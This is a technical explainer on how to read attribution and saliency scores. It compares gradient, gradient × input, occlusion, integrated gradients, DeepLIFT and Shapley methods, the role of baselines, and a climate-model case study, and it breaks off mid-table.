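# How to read the numbers in saliency and attribution scores: comparability, baselines and zeros

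## What an attribution score is

Feature attribution methods explain what a predictive model does with a particular input, such as a photograph or a loan application, by giving each part of that input a number. This number, the *attribution score*, measures how much that part mattered to the output. With images, people usually colour each pixel by its score and call the result a heatmap or a saliency map.

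Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and the results often disagree. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations put the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to built-in mathematical choices that users rarely see.

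### One input, one output

Attribution methods treat a model as a function, f, that takes n features, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one number, f(x). A feature can be an applicant's income or the brightness of a pixel. Most models return several numbers, so somebody has to choose which one to explain. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) examined a network that produced a score for each of 1,000 kinds of object. An attribution score for that network applies to one photograph and one of the 1,000 outputs, and every score may change with a different photograph or output.

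Choosing the output also means choosing an *output scale*. Classifiers usually compute raw scores and convert them into probabilities at the last step. In a two-class model the raw score is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so a raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability p of 0.5. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores because the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall.

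Computing scores on the probability scale instead of the log-odds scale can reverse a comparison between them. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give an example where the log-odds are x₁ + x₂ and both features start at zero, for a probability of 0.5. If x₁ rises to 50 and x₂ stays at 0, the probability rises to practically 1, and x₁ gets credit for the whole increase of 0.5. If both rise to 100, the probability is again practically 1, but the two features share the 0.5 equally, so x₁ gets 0.25. Its score is half what it was in the first case, although its value has doubled. On the log-odds scale, its score would have gone from 50 to 100.

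### The gradient

Change one feature by a tiny amount, hold the others fixed, and divide the change in the output by the change in the feature. The result is the slope of the output with respect to that feature, and the gradient is the list of all n slopes:

gradient score of feature i = ∂f/∂xᵢ at x

The gradient with respect to feature i is the rate at which the output rises per unit of that feature, at the current input. Simonyan and colleagues used the absolute value of this slope as their saliency score. A small change to a pixel with a high score changes the class score a lot. The size of the slope depends on the feature's unit, so a slope per year is twelve times the slope per month.

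A slope describes a model only in the immediate neighbourhood of x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-feature model whose output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the slope is 0, but it would be odd to conclude that x had no effect on the output, which is 1 there and would be 0 at x = 0.

### Scores that compare with a baseline

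We need something to compare the output with before we can credit a feature with part of it. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that people assign blame by imagining the case in which the cause was absent. The *baseline*, b = (b₁, …, bₙ), is the input that represents absence. One can also average over many baselines drawn from a *reference distribution*, such as the training data.

The cheapest method of this kind is gradient × input:

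xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input is the change in output that would come from moving feature i from zero to its current value if the current slope stayed the same throughout. In the model that flattens at 1, an input of 2 gets a score of 2 × 0 = 0. Like the gradient alone, the score is zero even though moving the input from 0 to 2 changes the output.

Occlusion skips slopes and runs the model again:

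f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

Occlusion measures how much the output falls when one feature alone is set to its baseline value. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Their "feature" was therefore a whole patch, and Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) show in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the map changes with patch size. Occlusion is one kind of *ablation*, the general term for substituting a stand-in value to see what happens.

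Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the slope over a path:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at b + α(x − b) dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x. The score is the feature's distance from its baseline value times its average slope along that line. In the flattening model, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. In practice, a program adds up the slopes at 20 to 300 points on the line. Ancona and colleagues point out that occlusion also equals a distance times an average slope, except that only feature i moves.

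DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces slopes with ratios of finite differences:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × mᵢ

DeepLIFT finds the multiplier mᵢ by running both the baseline and the input through the network. At every nonlinear unit, it divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input, then combines these ratios backwards through the layers, as the chain rule combines derivatives. The feature's score is its difference from baseline times mᵢ. This is the simpler version, the Rescale rule; another, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative changes separately. Working unit by unit is fast, but it can give different scores for two networks that compute exactly the same function, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with an example.

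The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Write v(S) for the output when the features in a set S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. Then the score of feature i is

Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change from adding feature i. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the Shapley value is the average change in output when the feature joins, over all orders of adding the features. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ values of v, and for more than about 20 features people generally settle for an approximation.

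A feature's Shapley value depends on how absent features are modelled. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define v(S) for their widely used SHAP scores as the expected output given the known values in S, so the starting point is the average prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, applied that definition to a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The seven unused features got non-zero scores because they were correlated with the rest of the data, but they got zeros when a single baseline was used instead.

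The methods can give very different scores even for a simple function. Let the output be the smaller of two features, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | (slopes) |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
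| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, so occlusion credits each with the full amount. For the Shapley value, features are added one at a time, and the output rises only when the second is added. Each feature is second in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. Along the straight line that integrated gradients follows, x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so x₂ gets no credit.

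### Completeness

The outputs at the input and at the baseline differ by 1 in this example, and most of the sums in the table match that. *Completeness* is the property that they always do:

c₁ + … + cₙ = f(x) − f(b)

where cᵢ is the score of feature i. The same property goes by "summation-to-delta" in the DeepLIFT paper, "efficiency" in game theory and "local accuracy" in Lundberg and Lee. Integrated gradients has it, apart from numerical error, and so does the Shapley value, with the average prediction in place of f(b) for SHAP. DeepLIFT has it too, though Ancona and colleagues found that it fails in networks where activations multiply one another. Occlusion lacks it. Gradient × input has it for linear models and a few other special cases.

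Completeness fixes only the total of the scores, not how that total is divided among the features. A rule that gave the entire difference to the first feature would satisfy it. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are both complete but divide min(x₁, x₂) differently, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

For a fixed value function v, the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies a short list of axioms, but the axioms do not determine v. For integrated gradients, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers new sets of axioms that do single out the method. These results also take the baseline as given.

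When the output at the baseline is close to zero, the scores add up to approximately the output itself, so the baseline is easy to overlook. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing such a baseline, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) includes a near-zero output in its definition of a baseline. Whether the output is near zero depends on its scale. In the example with x₁ + x₂, the output at the baseline is 0 in log-odds but 0.5 as a probability.

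### Stated and hidden baselines

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and the single-baseline Shapley value all take b as an explicit parameter, so users can report the value they chose. Gradient × input has no such parameter, but its baseline is implicitly zero, as Shrikumar and colleagues observe, because multiplying by xᵢ is the same as multiplying by xᵢ − 0. SHAP scores start from the average prediction over a dataset, so the choice of dataset determines the baseline. The plain gradient has no baseline.

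Software documentation does not always state a method's implicit baseline. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the guide to a library of attribution methods, mentions a baseline or reference value, "e.g. 0", under feature ablation but none under Input X Gradient. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that an all-zeros baseline can give counterintuitive scores because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. For a linear model with the mean as baseline, by contrast, a person of exactly average height gets a score of zero for height.

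### Two meanings of "global"

Ancona and colleagues call a slope "local" because it describes the model near x, and a contribution relative to a baseline "global" because it covers the whole distance from x to the baseline. Lundberg and Lee use "local" for anything that explains a single prediction, and Sarpong and Commey use "global" only for importance across a dataset. An integrated-gradients score for one photograph is therefore global in Ancona and colleagues' terms but local in Sarpong and Commey's.

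Sundararajan and Najmi set aside importance across a dataset as a separate problem. Sarpong and Commey give the example of SAGE, which also computes Shapley values but divides up the model's predictive performance over the data. Its scores are amounts of prediction error avoided, so they are in different units from a contribution to one applicant's log-odds.

From here on, a *sensitivity score* measures how fast the output changes with a feature, which helps in deciding what to change. A *contribution score* assigns a feature part of the difference between the output and its value at a baseline, which helps explain the current output. *Whole-model importance* is a feature's role across a dataset. "Sensitivity" has other meanings elsewhere. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for an axiom about non-zero scores, and in Captum it is a measure of how much an explanation shifts when the input changes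 slightly.

### Three questions for every score

Faced with any attribution score, a reader needs to know its point of comparison: a particular baseline, a set of baselines, or none.

A zero score means different things in different methods. In the example, the gradient of min(x₁, x₂) with respect to x₂ is zero because small changes to x₂ don't affect the output at that input. A zero from occlusion would mean that replacing x₂ with its baseline value left the output unchanged, but here the replacement changes it. A contribution score can also be zero because the feature is already at its baseline value.

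A reader might compare an attribution score with, for example, the scores of other features in the same input, the same feature's score in another input, or a score from another method. Even if one of these comparisons is valid, the others may not be.

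## Two investments: rate of return and amount contributed

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a model of two investments. It predicts an investor's total capital in ten years, C, from the amounts invested today:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

A dollar in investment 1 grows to $1.05 and a dollar in investment 2 grows to $10. An investor has put $100,000 into investment 1 and $1,000 into investment 2.

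| | Investment 1 | Investment 2 | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | 100,000 | 1,000 | dollars today |
| Slope | 1.05 | 10 | final dollars per dollar invested |
| Contribution, from a baseline of zero | 105,000 | 10,000 | final dollars |

The slopes tell the investor where to put more money. Another dollar in investment 2 adds almost ten times as much as another dollar in investment 1. The contributions tell her where the final $115,000 comes from, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from investment 1. So the ranking reverses, although both sets of numbers are correct. (The paper prints the contribution of investment 2 as $1,000, a slip, since its own total of $115,000 requires $10,000.)

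Changing the unit changes a slope but not a contribution. If the investor recorded investment 2 in thousands of dollars, its slope would be 10,000, but its contribution would still be $10,000.

The contributions in the table are gradient × input. Researchers first multiplied gradients by inputs because it made heatmaps look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the photograph itself. Ancona and colleagues argue that a better reason to multiply is that it turns a rate into an amount.

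### When the return levels off

In the investment model, the slope is the same however much money goes in, but in most models the slope changes with the input. One example is f(x) = min(x, 1), the flattening function from the previous section. It can describe an employer who matches an employee's savings dollar for dollar up to $1,000, where x is the employee's savings and f(x) is the employer's match, both in thousands of dollars.

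| Score, with a baseline of 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 1 |

An employee who has saved $500 is below the cap, and every contribution method attributes the employer's $500 payment to her savings. At $3,000, she is well above the cap. The average slope from $0 to $3,000 is ⅓, so integrated gradients gives $3,000 × ⅓ = $1,000.

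Researchers call this flattening *saturation*. An employee deciding whether to save another dollar needs the slope, which is 0 because her employer will not match that dollar. If she wants to know what her savings have already earned her, the contribution of 1 is the right answer. Gradient × input is harder to defend here because it is supposed to be an amount, yet it leaves out the whole $1,000.

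Sundararajan and colleagues turned this objection into an axiom: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, see less of a problem with zero slopes, because a smooth model with a slope of zero at one point also has small slopes at nearby points. The zero is therefore a fair description of the model near that point. That is true, but the baseline may be far from that point.

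### Groups of features

Features can also interact, and then it matters whether they are removed singly or together. To test contribution scores on groups, Ancona and colleagues defined a property called *Sensitivity-n*. A method has it if, for every set of n features, the scores add up to the drop in output when the whole set goes to zero:

sum of cᵢ over the set = f(x) − f(x with the whole set at zero)

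For n = 1, this defines occlusion with a zero baseline, and when n is the total number of features, it is completeness.

Ancona and colleagues examined gradient × input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output backwards through the network, dividing it at each unit in proportion to the incoming signals. They proved that these methods all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only when the model is linear, and that they then give identical scores.

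The linear half is easy to check because each formula reduces to weight times value. For the other half, we can use the earlier example, min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, and so does setting both to zero. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires both scores to be 1, but Sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to 1, so no pair of scores can satisfy both.

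The published proof assumes, not quite correctly, that every nonlinear model contains a pair of features like this. In min(x₁, 1) + min(x₂, 1), each feature's contribution levels off but the two features do not interact, and both occlusion and integrated gradients give the correct total for every set of features. Gradient × input fails there once a feature passes 1. Curvature alone can therefore make gradient × input fail, but it takes an interaction to make all of the methods fail.

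*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for a smooth enough model, any method that satisfies three common axioms (completeness, sensitivity and linearity) gives gradient × input plus a remainder. The remainder is zero if the model is linear.

Ancona and colleagues also measured how far the methods fall short on image and text networks of 2017. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of features of a given size and correlated the sum of each set's scores with the change in output when they set those features to zero. They used set sizes from one feature to about 80% of the features, and averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs per dataset. This test is weaker than Sensitivity-n because the correlation would be perfect even if every sum were twice the change in output.

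Occlusion was best at identifying the few most important features, but in every experiment its correlation fell steadily as the sets of features grew. For larger sets with interacting features, Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT gave very similar results, except in a text network that multiplies activations together. On Inception V3, the largest image network in the study, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of the change in output. On a shallow network for film reviews, all the methods had nearly maximal correlations at almost every set size. This network behaved like a linear model, in which each word contributes the same amount regardless of the words around it.

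An image of a handwritten zero shows why the number of pixels changed together matters. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. When Ancona and colleagues set pixels to zero one after another, starting with the highest scores, occlusion's ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. They suggest that changing a single pixel in the middle matters little, but changing many of them removes evidence that the digit is a zero.

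### One list of numbers cannot do both jobs

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that in general no method can give both sensitivity and contribution in the same score, at least for one reasonable definition of each.

Their proof concerns piecewise-linear models. These include networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region it computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, called the *bias*.

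Their requirement for sensitivity, *weak dependence*, is that the scores be the same at every input within a region and depend only on that region's weights and bias. The plain gradient meets it.

Their version of *completeness* is looser than the one in the previous section. The scores don't have to sum to any particular value, but some formula must recover the output f(x) from the scores and the input x. If the method uses a baseline b, the formula must recover f(x) − f(b) from x, b and the scores at both.

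The proof is mostly a matter of counting. With D features, a region has D weights and one bias, which makes D + 1 numbers, but there are only D scores. Two different linear functions must therefore share the same scores, and no formula can recover two different outputs from them. (Strictly, this assumes that the scores vary continuously with the weights and bias. Otherwise one could hide two numbers in one by interleaving their digits.)

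The slopes at the baseline and at the input don't determine how much the employer pays. For example, the employer could pay min(x, 1) or min(x, 2), in thousands of dollars. Both functions have a slope of 1 at the baseline of 0 and a slope of 0 at x = 3, but at x = 3 the employer pays $1,000 under the first and $2,000 under the second.

Srinivas and Fleuret note some exceptions. A network without biases has no bias term to lose, and if the input and the baseline lie in the same region, the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from the other. The investment model meets both conditions, so multiplying its slopes by the amounts invested and adding the products gives the $115,000.

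A function of two features illustrates the conflict. It equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is (0, 0).

| Input | Slopes at the input | Share of the line with slopes (1, 3) | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | ⅔ | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | ½ | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | ¼ | (10, 6) |

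At all three inputs, the slope of x₁ is three times that of x₂, but integrated gradients ranks x₂ higher at (1.5, 1.5), ties the features at (2, 2), and ranks x₁ higher at (4, 4). At (4, 4), the average slope of x₁ is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3 = 2.5, so its attribution is 4 × 2.5 = 10.

The scores at 1.5 and 2 make sense as amounts contributed, though Srinivas and Fleuret call them counter-intuitive. Integrated gradients would give the same scores to two separate investments. The first pays $1 on the first dollar and $3 on each dollar after that, and the second pays $3 on the first dollar and $1 on each dollar after that. With $1.50 in each, the first has paid $2.50 and the second $3.50. The next dollar should still go into the first, which has paid less so far but now pays $3 on each additional dollar.

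Their remedy is to give scores to the biases as well as the features. For a ReLU network with biases β₁, β₂ and so on,

f(x) = Σ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ βₖ × ∂f/∂βₖ

The slopes for the features, together with the bias terms, are the *full gradient*. It is constant within a region, as required, and recovers the output exactly. For example, a network can compute min(x, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which has two biases of 1. At x = 3, the input's slope is 0, the bias outside the ReLU scores 1 and the bias inside it scores 0.

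The sum is now right, but the credit for the employer's $1,000 goes to a constant in the network, which doesn't much help an employee who wants to know what her savings earned. Where the credit goes also depends on how the network is built. If the same function is written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the credit goes to a bias inside a ReLU.

For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the bias terms and the pixel scores into a single heatmap called FullGrad. When they blacked out the lowest-scoring pixels in ImageNet photographs, the output changed less with FullGrad's ranking than with the rankings of four other methods. But FullGrad again gives each pixel a single score, and they acknowledge that it cannot have both properties.

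### Captum's switch

Users of the attribution library Captum can switch from contributions to something closer to sensitivities by turning off one setting. Captum's documentation page *Integrated Gradients* lists this setting as `multiply_by_inputs`, which is on by default. Despite its name, it multiplies by the input minus the baseline. If the user supplies no baseline, Captum uses zero for every feature, so the default scores are contributions measured from an all-zeros input. Captum's GradientShap method, which averages over several baselines, has the same setting, also on by default.

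Captum's documentation calls the result with the switch off "local attribution" and cites Ancona and colleagues. But the source code still averages the slope along the line from the baseline to the input and omits only the final multiplication, so the result still depends on the baseline. For min(x, 1) at x = 3, where the slope is 0, baselines of 0, 0.5 and 2 give ⅓, ⅕ and 0 respectively.

Turning the switch off also invalidates Captum's check on numerical accuracy. On request, Captum compares the sum of the scores with the difference between the two outputs, even when the switch is off and the two need not match. In the example with a baseline of 0, the scores sum to ⅓ and the outputs differ by 1, so the check would show a discrepancy of ⅔ however finely the program divided the line.

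The average slope can still be useful if people who report it label it as a slope. *Beyond Attention* (2026) reports it alongside ordinary integrated gradients for a model that distinguishes people with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people by their gut microbes. Here the slope is the change in the model's raw score per unit of a species' abundance. It can identify a species with a strong effect per unit even if the sample contains almost the same amount of that species as the baseline, but *Beyond Attention* warns against reading the slope as a complete attribution.

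### Unstable labels

*GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) cites Ancona and colleagues but describes gradient × input as a local method, whereas Ancona and colleagues list it as global. There is a case for each label. Gradient × input is an amount measured from zero, like other contributions, but it uses only the slope at the input and so fails under saturation. It also lacks both of the properties that Srinivas and Fleuret defined. For min(x, 1), the score changes from 0.3 to 0.5 as x does, even though x stays within one region, and at x = 3 the score is 0 regardless of the cap's height.

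In *The Directed Prediction Change* (2025), Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues call the terms "local" and "global" misleading because "global" has the two meanings described earlier. They prefer "baseline-oriented" for contributions and keep "local" for sensitivities.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, use three families of scores: sensitivity, attribution with an implicit baseline (gradient × input and LRP) and attribution with an explicit one (integrated gradients and SHAP). They compared them on a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos in meteorology. Because the equations are known, they could calculate a separate correct answer for each family without using the network. They concluded that the families answer different questions rather than giving rival estimates of one true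 explanation. They also found that the network's scores could differ most from the correct answers where it forecast best.

### Which kind of score to ask for

Ancona and colleagues recommend sensitivity scores for working out how to change an input to get a different output, such as when making tiny changes to an image to fool a classifier (an adversarial attack). But they think that measuring the effect of a feature's presence, as contribution scores do, is "usually desirable from an explanation method".

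They give no evidence about what people usually want, which surely varies. An auditor who asks how a fund reached its present value wants contributions. An investor with another $1,000 to invest wants slopes, as does an engineer who needs to know how far a small sensor error would shift a forecast. The two kinds of score can have opposite signs, as a later example of a refused loan shows.

Potyka and colleagues make the strongest case for sensitivity, at least for smooth models with continuous features. They define a score as quantitatively faithful if it predicts the effect of a small change in the input, with an error that shrinks faster than the change itself. Only the gradient satisfies this definition. They then measured the rank correlation between several methods' scores and the weights of logistic regression models. The gradient's correlation was 1 on all three datasets, while SHAP's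 was 0.17 on diabetes data, −0.07 on banknotes and 0.27 on breast cancer.

Potyka and colleagues take this as a sign that SHAP fails to capture the models' true behaviour. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because a contribution depends on the feature's value as well as its weight. In the investment model, the contributions are exactly right, yet their rank correlation with the weights is −1. The experiment does show that people should not read SHAP scores as weights.

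Tests of attribution methods often have a built-in bias towards one kind of score. Iselborn and colleagues ran integrated gradients with Captum's switch on and off, using neural networks trained on credit records and on photographs of skin lesions. One test replaced features with their baseline values, in order of score, and recorded the change in the prediction. Scores computed with the switch on did better on this test. The plain gradient did barely better than random numbers, even for linear models, where it describes the effect of any change exactly. The researchers' own test also accounts for whether each replacement raised or lowered the feature. Scores computed with the switch off did better on that test, though less clearly for the photographs.

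People use contribution scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such predictions can be no better than guessing. As an example, they cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment. The proof covers every method that is complete and also *linear*, meaning that in a model without interactions it scores each feature as if that feature were alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP both meet these conditions.

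When a model has only one feature, completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(b). If the score at x = 3 is 1, the output is 1 higher there than at the baseline, but the curve could be rising, falling or flat at x = 3. A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues extends this to many features. It shows that, in the worst case, the scores would mislead the user, because any model class flexible enough to include typical neural networks contains models for which this happens. They also found average-case failures, in theory for random polynomials and in experiments on eight standard datasets.

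The gradient avoids the problem for very small changes, but it can mislead about larger ones. It would mislead an employee considering cutting her savings from $3,000 to $500, for example. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend rerunning the model with the changed inputs as many times as necessary. An investor considering moving $50,000 from investment 1 to investment 2 doesn't need an attribution score. She can put the new amounts into the formula and get 1.05 × 50,000 + 10 × 51,000 = $562,500.

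## One year's temperature map explained against four baselines

The contributions in the investment model, $105,000 and $10,000, are measured from a baseline of nothing invested. The investor may prefer to compare herself with last year, when she had, say, $90,000 in investment 1 and $3,000 in investment 2. The model would then have predicted $124,500, or $9,500 more than it does now. Measured from last year, investment 1 contributes 1.05 × (100,000 − 90,000) = $10,500, and investment 2's contribution becomes negative, at 10 × (1,000 − 3,000) = −$20,000.

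In any linear model with weights w, the score of feature i is

wᵢ × (xᵢ − bᵢ)

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that wᵢxᵢ is the answer for a baseline where every bᵢ is zero, although it looks like the only possible answer. Scientists often learn more when the baseline is the average of the data, because the scores then show which unusual features of an input matter. Averaging the scores over many baselines, a remedy listed in *FRInGe* (2026), still requires a choice of baselines. In a linear model, it gives the same scores as using their average as the single baseline.

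### A network that reads temperature maps

Mamalakis and colleagues found that climate researchers typically did not mention their baseline. To see how much the baseline matters, they used 80 runs of one climate model, CESM2, each covering 1850 to 2100. All the runs have the same outside influences, such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions. From 2015 on, these influences come from a scenario called SSP3-7.0. The runs differ in their natural variations, such as the El Niño cycle. Averaging over the runs largely cancels these variations and leaves the *forced* temperature, the part due to outside influences.

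The network takes a map of one run's average temperatures for one year, at 10,512 points, and predicts that year's forced global mean temperature. It is small, with two hidden layers of eight and five units. Mamalakis and colleagues trained it on 70 runs and tested it on the other ten, where its average error was 0.068°C.

They then explained one prediction, for 2022 in the 80th run. The network predicted 15.4°C, which was almost exactly right. They used integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by calculating them for small parts of a network and combining the results backwards through the network. Both methods accept any baseline. Both are also complete, so the baseline fixes the total of the scores, which are in degrees.

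| Baseline | Output at baseline | Total of the scores | Regions that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

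With the zero map as the baseline, the question is why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet above 0°C. A simpler reading is that tropical temperatures are so far above 0°C that even a modest weight gives a tropical point a high score. A network that merely averaged the map would produce much the same picture. The baseline is also arbitrary, because it depends on where the Celsius scale puts zero, and the training data included no map with 0°C everywhere.

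With the 1850–1880 baseline, the scores explain what made 2022 warmer by 1.3°C. Much of the deep tropics no longer contributes, and land and ocean in the middle latitudes contribute most. The high latitudes warmed a great deal but score close to zero, which means that the average slope there is small. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that polar temperatures naturally vary too much to be a good guide to forced warming. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

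The 2025 map contains a strong El Niño-cycle pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific. Neither method highlights it, as one would hope with a network trained to predict only the forced temperature. The scores divide up a total of −0.3°C, which is the difference between two predictions. The network's typical error is almost a quarter of that size, so some of the total may be error.

With the 2070–2100 baseline, most of the globe has negative scores because 2022 was cooler than that period. The regions that stand out are nearly the same as with the 1850–1880 baseline, but with the opposite sign. A linear model would behave this way, since its weights stay the same and only the sign of xᵢ − bᵢ changes.

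The Himalayas stand out in both of these long comparisons but not against the zero map, probably because average temperatures in high mountains are not far from 0°C. A point at exactly 0°C would score zero whatever its weight. So the Himalayas explain little of why the planet is at 15.4°C rather than 0°C, but they help the network distinguish 2022 from the nineteenth century. Someone who saw only the zero-baseline map could easily conclude that the network doesn't use them.

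### Why the colours don't match

The colour scale on the zero-baseline heatmaps is five times as wide as on the others, so the same shade stands for five times as many degrees. A pale patch in the tropics on one map can represent a larger score than a dark patch over the Himalayas on another. Some difference in scale is unavoidable because completeness fixes the total of each map's scores. Over 10,512 points, a total of 15.4°C averages about 0.0015°C per point, while 1.3°C averages 0.00012°C and −0.3°C averages −0.00003°C. The 2025 map would be almost blank if all the maps shared one scale.

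The network's output rises by 1.3°C from the 1850–1880 map to the 2022 map and by another 2.6°C to the 2070–2100 map. These add up to 3.9°C, the difference between the outputs for the earliest map (14.1°C) and the latest (18°C). In a linear model, the scores at each point would add up in the same way. With integrated gradients in a nonlinear model, they may not, because the straight line from the earliest map to the latest need not pass through the 2022 map.

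Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues explain this by the task being nearly linear; in an exactly linear model, the two methods must agree. But someone who compared integrated gradients from the zero map with Deep SHAP from the 1850–1880 map would see a large difference and might attribute it to the methods rather than the different baselines. Mamalakis and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the analysis with 12 hidden layers instead of two.

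### Why this rather than that

Many philosophers hold that every why-question is implicitly about why one thing happened *rather than another*. They call the thing that happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too.

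The baseline serves as the foil, the alternative that the actual result is compared with. A feature already at its baseline value gets no credit, just as Elizabeth's being hot is left out of the explanation when it explains both the fact and the foil. *The Explanation Game* (2019) concludes that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference distribution deliberately, instead of leaving it as an implementation detail of the software.

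Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, propose that users name a reference *output* instead, such as an item's usual price. In their example, two people bid 1,100 and 900 in an auction, and the item sells for the higher bid. With no bids as the baseline, the bidders' Shapley values are 650 and 450. But suppose the seller would have refused any price below 1,000 and wants to know where the extra 100 came from. The first bidder then deserves all of it, because the second would not have paid 1,000.

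Naming the output doesn't fully determine the baseline, because many inputs can produce that output. Bids of 1,000 and 900 give a price of 1,000, and so do bids of 900 and 1,000. The Shapley values are 100 and 0 with the first pair as the baseline, and 150 and −50 with the second. Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest averaging over several such inputs, or keeping the original baseline and explaining only the part of the output above the reference value. Many maps, including the 1850–1880 average, would likewise make the temperature network predict 14.1°C.

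### Does a classifier need only one baseline?

Mamalakis and colleagues think the choice of baseline matters less for classifiers, since the classes already supply the alternatives. They write that a single baseline "should suffice" for classification if it contains no information and makes every class equally likely. This convention is still common. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), for example, says the baseline should produce a neutral prediction.

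The argument is reasonable when there are only two classes, because evidence for one is evidence against the other. With three or more, the person asking for an explanation has to specify the alternative. Shih and colleagues developed GANMEX for such questions, and give the example of a classifier for apples, oranges and bananas. A round shape helps explain why the classifier chose apple, but not why it chose apple rather than orange.

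In a small linear model, there are two places to put the orange. Let the raw score for apple be round + red, and the raw score for orange be round + orange colour. The input is a red apple, with round = 1, red = 1 and orange colour = 0. An orange has round = 1, red = 0 and orange colour = 1.

| Output explained | Baseline | Round | Red | Orange colour | Total |
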